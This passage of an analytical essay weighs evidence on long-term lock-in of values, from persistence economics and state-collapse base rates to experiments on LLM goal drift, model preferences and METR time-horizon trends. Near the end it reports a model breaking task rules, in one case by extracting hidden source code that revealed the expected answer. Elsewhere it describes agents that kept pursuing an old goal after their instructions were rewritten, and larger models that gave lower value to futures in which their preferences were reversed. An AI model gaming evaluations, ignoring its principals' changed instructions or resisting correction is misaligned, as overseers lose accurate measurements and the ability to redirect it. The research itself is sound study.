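*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), by Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nunn, is more relevant to values. It tests the economist Ester Boserup's suggestion that beliefs about women's proper place grew out of the division of labour in societies that used the plough, and outlived it. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so in these societies men worked in the fields and women worked in the home.

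Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn used ethnographic records to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs. In countries where that share is higher, fewer women now work outside the home, and people are less supportive of gender equality. Unequal societies might have been quicker to adopt the plough, so they also used differences in climate and soil. Wheat and barley benefit from ploughing much more than millet and sorghum do, so which crops the land suited should have affected whether people used ploughs, regardless of their beliefs.

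The study then looked at the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Although these children had grown up under the same laws and in the same economy, those whose ancestors used the plough still held less egalitarian views. This suggests that families pass the beliefs on.

Even if all of this is right, it falls far short of showing lock-in. The study shows that differences between groups have lasted, not that the beliefs themselves stayed fixed. A difference can persist for centuries while both groups' values change greatly. Women's employment, for example, has risen enormously in many countries with a history of ploughing.

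### Kelly's critique

The economic historian Morgan Kelly doubts the statistics in persistence studies. Researchers usually judge a result by its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate). By convention, a t-statistic above about 2 is significant, because chance alone should produce one that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. Persistence studies often report values of 4 or 5.

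The 5% figure holds only if each place is a separate piece of evidence, but neighbouring places resemble one another. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated 250 towns scattered over a square and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" one. The two sets of values were independent random noise, each varying smoothly across the map. With standard errors that ignored the similarity between neighbours, 38% of simulations gave a t-statistic above 2, and 8% above 4. For estimating an average, the 250 towns gave only about as much information as 12 independent ones.

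A significant result is then much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a real effect would produce a t-statistic above 2 in 90% of studies. If chance alone does so 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 18, and a significant result would raise the probability that the effect is real from 10% to 67%. If chance alone does so 38% of the time, the ratio is about 2.4, and the probability rises only to 21%.

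Kelly first made the criticism in a 2019 paper, also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, which covered 27 persistence studies. In *Understanding Persistence*, he applied three basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

The 2024 paper covers 30 studies from leading journals and takes one main regression from each. Adding simple controls for geographical trends, such as a variable for each world region, made 11 of the 30 results insignificant. Conley and Kelly then controlled for trends more flexibly and calculated standard errors by dividing the map into a few large areas, usually four. Only two of the 30 results were then significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. If none of the effects were real, one or two would be expected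 to pass at 5% by chance, and about three at 10%.

Conley and Kelly write that history may have a lasting effect even though the available data are too poor to measure it. They say that they are not trying to disprove any particular study, and that other regressions in the same paper may hold up better than the one they checked. Defenders of a persistence study can therefore point to its other evidence, such as the comparisons between immigrants' children in the plough study. These comparisons avoid only part of the problem, because the countries the parents came from are neighbours with a good deal in common.

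So persistence studies are only weak evidence that values last for centuries. They are not strong evidence against it either, because the stricter tests would miss many real effects.

### Technologies that are hard to replace

Economists also have a model of how something can become locked in without anyone intending it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur imagines two technologies, A and B, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Half of the potential users start out preferring A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks whichever technology is better for them at that moment.

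Suppose that people who prefer B value it by an extra amount $g$, and that each earlier user of a technology adds $r$ to its value. They will choose A anyway once

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{g}{r},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier users. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. Until that point the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of coin tosses, so it is certain to reach the threshold for one technology or the other eventually. If a lead of ten is enough on either side, this takes 100 users on average, and each technology is equally likely to win. Without the benefit from earlier users, the two would simply share the market.

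Arthur's model very closely fits the definition of lock-in based on uncertainty, since the winner is unpredictable at the start but becomes predictable by the end. But the model assumes that no third technology appears and that nobody organises a joint switch. Real technologies do get replaced, so the model supports claims of persistence only while those assumptions hold.

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that it won through early accidents and then stayed because typists had learned it and employers bought the machines that typists knew. He cited US Navy tests from the 1940s in which typists who switched to the rival layout patented by August Dvorak gained so much speed that the retraining soon paid for itself.

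Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy tests had poor controls and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. A government test in 1956 found no benefit from retraining typists. They concluded that there was no good evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard, and that people usually find a way to switch when the gain is large enough.

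Both sides agree that QWERTY has lasted, but they disagree about whether it lasted despite a clearly better alternative. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, QWERTY provides little evidence about whether a bad arrangement can survive once people have a strong reason to replace it, which is the kind of persistence that worries people about lock-in. QWERTY has also lasted only a century and a half, which is very short compared with a million years.

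### AI and unrest in China

There is some direct evidence about whether AI helps governments stay in power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of Chinese government contracts for facial-recognition AI with data on local protests and other unrest. They found that local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

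The study used the weather to test whether unrest leads police to buy more AI and whether those purchases reduce unrest, because a simple correlation could have another cause. For example, a city might have both protests and new cameras because it was growing quickly. People are less likely to protest in bad weather, which should not otherwise affect what the police buy, so changes in unrest that come from the weather can help show how unrest affects purchases. In the other direction, the study found that good protest weather was followed by less protest in places where the police had already bought more AI.

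The companies that won the contracts also later developed more new software, for both commercial customers and the government. Beraja and colleagues suggest that AI and the regime could reinforce each other, with AI helping the regime control unrest and the regime's spending helping to improve AI. In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), they report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial-recognition AI, especially in years of domestic unrest.

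This is better evidence about cause and effect than most persistence studies offer. It also bears on motive, since governments bought the technology when they felt threatened. But it covers only a few years and one technology, and fewer protests do not necessarily mean a longer-lived regime. The data on unrest also come from news reports, so if officials who buy more cameras are also better at keeping protests out of the news, the real effect is smaller than the measured one.

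### How much the record could ever show

Suppose researchers had watched a group of similar institutions for a combined $T$ years and seen none fail. If each has a constant hazard rate $r$ and they fail independently, the chance of this is $e^{-rT}$, which is below 5% whenever $r$ is greater than $\ln 20/T$, or about $3/T$. The researchers could therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about $3/T$.

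An institution with even odds of lasting a million years has a failure rate of about 1 in 1.4 million a year. Setting $3/T$ equal to that rate gives a $T$ of about 4.3 million years of observation without a failure. The 324 states in Scheffer's main sample lasted about 200 years each, or some 65,000 years in total. Even if none had fallen, that record would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 1 in 22,000 a year. At that rate, an institution has even odds of lasting 15,000 years.

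The real record is worse than this in one respect, because the survival of one state is not independent of the survival of others. Kemp mentions the collapse of the Bronze Age network of states, which historians conventionally date to 1177 BC. States that trade with each other or share a climate can fall together, so a hundred of them surviving the same quiet century is weaker evidence than a hundred independent cases would be.

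The assumption of a constant rate matters even more. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed estimating how long something will last from its present age alone, assuming that we are seeing it at a random point in its life. The chance that it will last at least another $k$ times its present age is then $1/(1+k)$. An institution that was already 5,000 years old would have about a 0.5% chance of lasting another million years, compared with practically no chance under a constant 0.5% annual risk of ending. Nobody can tell from 5,000 years of data which assumption would hold over the next million, so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of formula.

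### Whether AI breaks the comparison

The historical record suggests that ordinary states are unlikely to last indefinitely. If an established state has about a 0.5% risk of collapse each year, that risk would have to fall by a factor of about 7,000 for the state to have even odds of lasting a million years. Those who think AGI could reduce the risk this much argue that it would remove the main causes of past collapses, including the death of leaders and dependence on human supporters. If they are right, a state run by AI systems would be so unlike Rome or the Ming dynasty that we could infer very little about its lifespan from theirs.

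Scheffer gives this view some support in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). He says the team left out recent states partly because modern states behave fundamentally differently, and adds that modern technology and economic cooperation may have made states more stable. If the results may not apply to today's states, they can hardly rule out a far more durable state built on AGI.

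But a reduction of 7,000 times requires removing almost every cause of failure, not just the largest. Even if AI eliminated 99% of the risk, the remaining 1% would limit how long a state could last, and the historical record may not show what that remaining risk is. Scheffer's co-author Tim Kohler argues that droughts, invasions and other shocks are often only triggers, and that whether they bring a state down depends on how it works internally. Environmental damage, growing inequality and conflict within the elite may all weaken a state over time. AI would not obviously end any of these, though a government that no longer needed its people's support might be able to ignore some of them.

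Past states' chances of survival also seem to have varied very little between forms of government, according to Scheffer. This counts against the idea that a well-designed constitution could make a state permanent, although all of those governments relied on people to run them.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly about how to interpret the history of technology, and much less about the technology itself. They conclude that such disputes call for a wider range of experts than computer scientists and technology leaders. Choosing a reference class for lock-in also calls for a wider range of experts. An engineer may know whether AI systems can replace soldiers and officials, but historians are also needed to judge whether a state would then stop failing for the reasons states have failed in the past.

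## Experiments and usage data from current AI systems

Nobody can test AGI yet, but researchers can test today's large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some experiments test whether a model keeps pursuing a goal that someone has given it, and others test whether it has consistent preferences of its own. Both are relevant to the premise about stable goals. Data on how people use chatbots are relevant to persistence, because models and users might reinforce each other's beliefs without anyone planning it.

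### Keeping a goal under pressure

A language model becomes an agent when developers give it tools and let it act over many steps. At each step it works from its context, which is all the text so far. Context length is measured in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. The context begins with a system prompt, the instructions from whoever runs the agent. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time.

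Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as portfolio managers at a fictional investment firm. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter the agent saw new stock prices and decided what to buy and sell. No stock served both goals, so the agent's trades showed which one it was pursuing.

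The researchers then sent messages that favoured the other goal. An agent that was supposed to cut emissions might read about more profitable competitors, or get an email saying that pension funds needed higher returns. No message directly told the agent to change its goal. The drift score is the fall in the share of its budget that the agent put into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2.

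When the prompt only stated the goal, the scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Adding a few sentences, including one that called this the agent's "one and only goal", almost eliminated the drift, so much of it may have come from a loosely worded instruction.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then recognise when to switch back. All four models drifted more after longer profit-seeking phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters (over 90,000 tokens), though it was sometimes slightly slow to sell its old stocks.

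Length alone does not seem to explain the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length, the models drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of those replies. Agents may be copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations used to support this explanation were not statistically significant.

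Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the same simulation, with a more explicit prompt and 10 runs per experiment. Over 30 quarters of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini showed little or no drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for 10 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the record included a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held.

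This result matters for the proposal in *AGI and Lock-in* to prevent drift by resetting AI systems to an earlier state. A fresh copy has not drifted, but it may pick up drift from its predecessor's records. The institution could tell the copy only what it needs to know, but a copy that has to continue earlier work needs some account of it. The effect also varies with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, most models recovered fully from a bad record. (The researchers ran that experiment only five times per model.)

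An AI agent's behaviour can also be stable because it keeps doing what it did before, even when its instructions change. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters to give the agent the opposite goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An institution could hardly rely on this kind of stability, since the same tendency makes these models continue another model's mistakes.

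AI agents keep some goals more reliably than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of conflicting values. The agents readily broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. Violations tended to increase as the context grew. An institution whose values fit badly with what its models learned in training could therefore see more drift than tests of ordinary goals suggest.

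Over longer periods, failures can be sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's context window was. Running several copies of a model would protect an institution only if the copies broke down independently of one another.

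Drift is easy to measure when two goals require opposite trades. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that no agreed test distinguishes drift from acceptable adaptation. An agent that changes its priorities after receiving new intelligence may be doing its job, or it may have misread its orders. Before measuring drift from a goal such as protecting democracy, somebody would have to decide what the goal requires in the new circumstances.

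A single drift score can also hide different faults. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes agents that lose their goal altogether from agents that keep it but lose track of what it refers to. Storing the original instructions more reliably would help with the first fault but might not help with the second.

### Whether models have preferences of their own

The goals in these experiments came from a prompt, which anyone running the agent can change. Lasting control would be more secure if the goals were part of the model itself. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences of this built-in kind in 23 models. They drew up 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had each model choose one outcome from each of many pairs. They usually repeated each question ten times and presented each pair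 in both orders.

They then checked whether one scale of utility, a number for how much the model values each outcome, could predict its choices. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. With $\Phi$ standing for the cumulative normal distribution, the model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right).$$

For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time.

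Larger models fitted this formula better, and their preferences were more consistent. The largest preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with 25% for random answers. In answers to open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

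A model's preferences can be consistent and still change the next time a company trains it. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately changed the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B by training it on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This result weakly supports the idea that an institution could give AI systems the values it wants. It also means that anyone else who gained access to the weights could replace those values just as easily.

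Critics doubt that such tests measure anything stable. *Style over Story* (2025) summarises earlier work in which small changes to the phrasing or order of a question substantially altered models' answers, including those to personality questionnaires. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the cultural values that models express in surveys belong to the models or come from the survey's design, and concluded that survey-based methods have significant limitations.

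*Utility Engineering* itself shows some sign of this. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome was listed as A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and they average the results over both orders, which turns it into a 50% preference. The averaging makes the formula fit much better, which supports their interpretation, but it also removes an inconsistency that a stricter test would count against the model.

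The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also remained highly correlated across versions of the test in six other languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software logs. This is compatible with much of what the critics say, because a correlation across outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike depends mostly on easy choices. Close choices could still change with the wording, and disputes about what a constitution requires are more like close choices.

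Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that models make consistent choices, then tested whether the preferences behind those choices affect anything else. Across seven newer models, a single ranking per model predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won, and the researchers used outcomes the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome.

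The model's work for an outcome it ranked highly won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so the preferences made no detectable difference. Work the model did after being urged to do well won 76.8% of the time, which shows that the judges could detect extra effort. Preferences might still affect other behaviour, such as which tasks a model refuses. But consistent answers to questions about outcomes are not enough to show that a model has goals that guide its behaviour, let alone lasting ones.

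Using AI to interpret people's values raises a related problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various things. The difference between the estimates for two items should match the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. The study is not about models' own values, but an institution would rely on similar judgements if it asked a stored AI system what its founders would have wanted.

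### Feedback between people and chatbots

Companies train language models on what people write, and people then learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues, proposes that this loop could entrench beliefs and reduce their variety. In its mathematical model, people and an AI system repeatedly count the same evidence. The AI gives the reported belief of each of $N-1$ people a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's reported belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means trusting a report as much as one's own view.

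Each time beliefs pass from the people to the AI and back, the weight of old evidence grows by a factor of $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor exceeds 1, old evidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so new evidence never corrects the errors in the earliest measurements. With 100 people and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ both at 0.12, the factor is 1.44, and after ten round trips the old evidence has about 38 times its original weight.

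The result depends heavily on whether trust falls as the group grows. If the AI gave all 100 people together only as much weight as one person, $\lambda_1$ would be 0.01 and the factor would equal $\lambda_2$. Lock-in would then happen only if people trusted the AI more than their own judgement. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups, so having many users does not guarantee lock-in.

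The researchers also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played a trusted authority that read everyone's opinions, combined them and reported back. On all four topics, the group converged close to one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because one model played every part, the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the agents received no new facts that could change their minds.

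The real-world data come from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with broad topics at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. Their diversity score depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main test used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

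If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend should also turn downwards when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. On the main measure, it did at all three version changes. The evidence was much weaker for one of the GPT-3.5 Turbo changes, where four of the six measures showed no significant fall. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, which controlled for user identity, all six measures fell after version changes, but only two fell significantly. The main measure fell just short of significance ($p = 0.07$).

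The loop is only one possible explanation for these drops. A new version may answer differently or be better at different tasks, and either could change what people type even if the company never trained it on users' messages. People may also have moved some work from one model to another, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the large differences in moral and political concepts. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap. The researchers are not certain why the drops occurred and suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

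What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect measure of what they believe. Someone can start using a chatbot mainly for tax questions without changing their religious beliefs. Even if the loop did narrow people's beliefs, a year of data cannot show whether they would widen again.

### From hours of testing to centuries

The 64 quarters in the goal-drift experiment represent 16 years, but the agent covers them in about 70,000 words of text, the length of a novel. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs. If those runs were independent, the chance of such drift is below about 1.25% per run, with 95% confidence. As with million-year institutions, showing at the same confidence that a million runs would have at least even odds of no drift would take over four million clean runs.

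Researchers could observe AI systems for a combined four million years by running many copies at once, which is impossible with governments. But running the same simulation four million times would reveal very little about the effects of an argument or technology that first appears in 300 years, because extra runs reduce uncertainty only about the conditions someone thought to include in the test.

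The models in these drift experiments also had fixed weights, and only the text in their context changed, whereas the premise requires learning that changes the weights. An agent that updated its weights every day could pass all the existing drift tests and still have different goals months later.

Failures in current models are not strong evidence against the premise either. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can show that a system has an ability but not that it lacks one, because better prompts or tools may bring the ability out. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one test, but 71% at the first attempt when other researchers gave it better tools. A few extra sentences had a similar effect on goal drift. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that no current method can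 reliably establish how an AI system would be inclined to act in new situations, so good behaviour in a test is limited evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

An institution's values can change even if no individual model drifts. AI companies regularly replace their models, and a long-lived institution would probably do the same. Each model might keep its goals perfectly until the institution replaced it with one trained slightly differently. An institution could also stay stable with models that drift badly if it reset them often enough.

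Suppose each new model's values have a correlation of 0.99 with its predecessor's, and the differences are random. After 100 generations, the correlation with the first model would be about 0.37. If an institution instead trained every new model to match a stored copy of the first, the correlation could stay at 0.99. No experiment described here came close to following values through 100 generations.

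Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences, even when they come from different companies. They suggest that overlapping training data may be the reason. If so, values could pass from one generation of models to the next without anyone intending it. But the values would also change when the training data changed, and a flaw in the data could affect every model at once.

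### How much the results should change anyone's mind

The likelihood ratios below are rough judgements. For example, the finding that newer models resist pressure might have a probability of 90% if very long-lasting goals are feasible and 65% if they are not, which gives a ratio of about 1.4. The two probabilities are close because companies want agents that follow instructions either way.

| Result | Premise | Likelihood ratio | Why it is not further from 1 |
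|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models barely drift under pressure | Stable goals | 1.4 | Short tests with fixed weights |
| Many models continue another model's drift | Stable goals | 0.9 | GPT-5.1 mostly avoided it, so better training may fix it |
| Larger models have more consistent preferences | Stable goals | 1.1 | Consistency at one time says little about change over time |
| Preferences do not affect the quality of work | Stable goals | 0.9 | It tests only one kind of behaviour |
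| Diversity falls after some version changes | Persistence | 1.1 | One year of data, with several other explanations |

If the four results on stable goals were independent, their combined ratio would be about 1.25, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 56%. They are not fully independent, because both drift results rely largely on the same stock-trading simulation.

A stronger test would let an agent keep learning through 50 rounds of retraining and compare each version with the original on close choices in unfamiliar situations. If its values stayed the same without repeated correction, a likelihood ratio of 3 might be reasonable, which would raise a probability of 50% to 75%. If its values kept changing despite determined efforts to fix them, and more capable models did no better, a ratio of about 0.4 would lower 50% to 29%. For persistence, a randomised experiment might justify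 a ratio of 2 if it showed that chatbots narrow people's beliefs and that the effect lasts long after people stop using them.

Even the retraining test would do little to distinguish stability for a thousand years from stability for a million. Suppose the institution retrains its models once a year. If each round had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the values, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no change in 50 rounds. If the chance per round were 1 in a million, that figure would be almost 100%. Seeing no change in 50 rounds would therefore favor the longer stability by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05.

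## Extrapolating trends and modelling AI progress

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive rely on several years of data about how quickly AI systems improve. Some forecasters extend a trend in measured performance, while others model the causes of progress, such as cheaper computing.

A forecast depends on assumptions about the years after the data end. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Coal extraction had been growing exponentially, but Adams wrongly assumed that this trend would continue and that everything else would follow it.

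### How quickly technology forecasts go wrong

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how fast forecasts lose accuracy when they extend past cost trends. They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer. Starting from various past dates, they worked out each technology's average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

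Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent. If $K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock and the forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ years of data, the variance of the error $t$ years ahead is

$$K^2\left(t+\frac{t^2}{m}\right).$$

The $t$ term comes from future shocks. The $t^2/m$ term comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With ten years of data, the typical error is $1.05K$ after one year, $4.5K$ after ten and $33K$ after a hundred.

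For solar panels, $K$ was about 0.15, so a typical forecast based on ten years of data would be wrong by a factor of about 1.2 after one year, 2 after ten years and 145 after a hundred.

The formula predicted fairly well how errors grow with time, but the actual squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting the formula for this makes the typical predicted error about 1.4 times as large.

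The study also left out 13 of its original 66 technologies because they had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude nuclear power, so the test probably makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. The longest forecasts covered 20 years, so the figure for a hundred years is itself an extrapolation.

### METR's time horizons

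The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, paid skilled professionals to do most of a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and recorded how long they took. AI systems then tried each task about eight times. For each system, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

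$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the task time horizon, the length at which the system succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty. A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if this trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

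In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised version with 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196.5 days using data since 2019, but 88.6 days using only data since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the table, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Starting from there, the two trends lead to very different places:

| Time after Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling every 196.5 days | Doubling every 88.6 days |
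|---|---|---|
| One year | 19 hours | 93 hours |
| Five years | 3,300 hours, or 20 working months | 8.5 million hours, or over 4,000 working years |

The projected horizons differ about 5-fold after one year and 2,500-fold after five. The choice of trend has less effect on the date at which AI reaches a given horizon. Counting from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the faster trend reaches one working month in early 2027 and the slower one in the summer of 2028. Either trend can therefore give a useful rough estimate of when AI will pass a fairly close threshold.

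Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data, which is some reason to prefer the longer record. But if something about AI changed in 2024, the older data would be misleading. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, which also affects the trend. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% in the revision, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The 196.5-day figure also combines results from two sets of tasks, because METR did not retest the oldest models.

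Nobody has decades of data on time horizons from which to estimate $K$. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Extending that relationship to the speed of METR's slower trend gives a $K$ of roughly 0.6 to 1, though this goes beyond their data, since even DNA sequencing, their fastest technology, improved more slowly. With seven years of data, the typical error after five years would then be a factor of about 6 to 19. This range assumes the drift stays the same, so it doesn't cover the trend speeding up or slowing down.

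A slowdown in the growth of time horizons would be hard to predict. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where such a curve would level off. If an exponential trend predicts a horizon of ten hours today, but horizons are in fact on an S-curve with a ceiling of 40 hours, the true horizon would be eight hours. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes (about 3 to 12 hours), which is far too wide to distinguish eight hours from ten.

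### The limits of the measurements

By 2026, METR was running short of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The January set included only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated how long the others would take. In March, it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its earlier results.

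Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model broke the rules of a task. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

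In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Such results can be informative about a particular model, but researchers can't simply add them to a trend line based on other tasks.

METR's next big update came on 20 November. In its full title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than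 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The definition of AGI covers every task, so a system could have a time horizon of a thousand years in programming and still not be AGI if it could not choose a good research question. Companies can train models by trial and error on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but this works less well where success is slow or hard to judge. The trend could therefore continue for years on the tasks METR finds easiest to measure, but AGI would arrive only when the slowest-improving abilities were good enough.

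### Progress inside AI companies

AI models appear less capable in companies' own records than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how often AI succeeds at their staff's tasks. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

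Much of this gap may come from whom the AI is compared with. METR bases its horizons on people who are new to a project, whereas a company's staff already know their work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than METR's own maintainers to fix problems in its software. Dividing OpenAI's 33-fold gap by 5 to 18 leaves roughly a two- to sevenfold gap.

A constant gap would also only delay the predicted progress. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 15 months on METR's faster trend and under three years on the slower one. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. That comparison covers only a few months, and staff may give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

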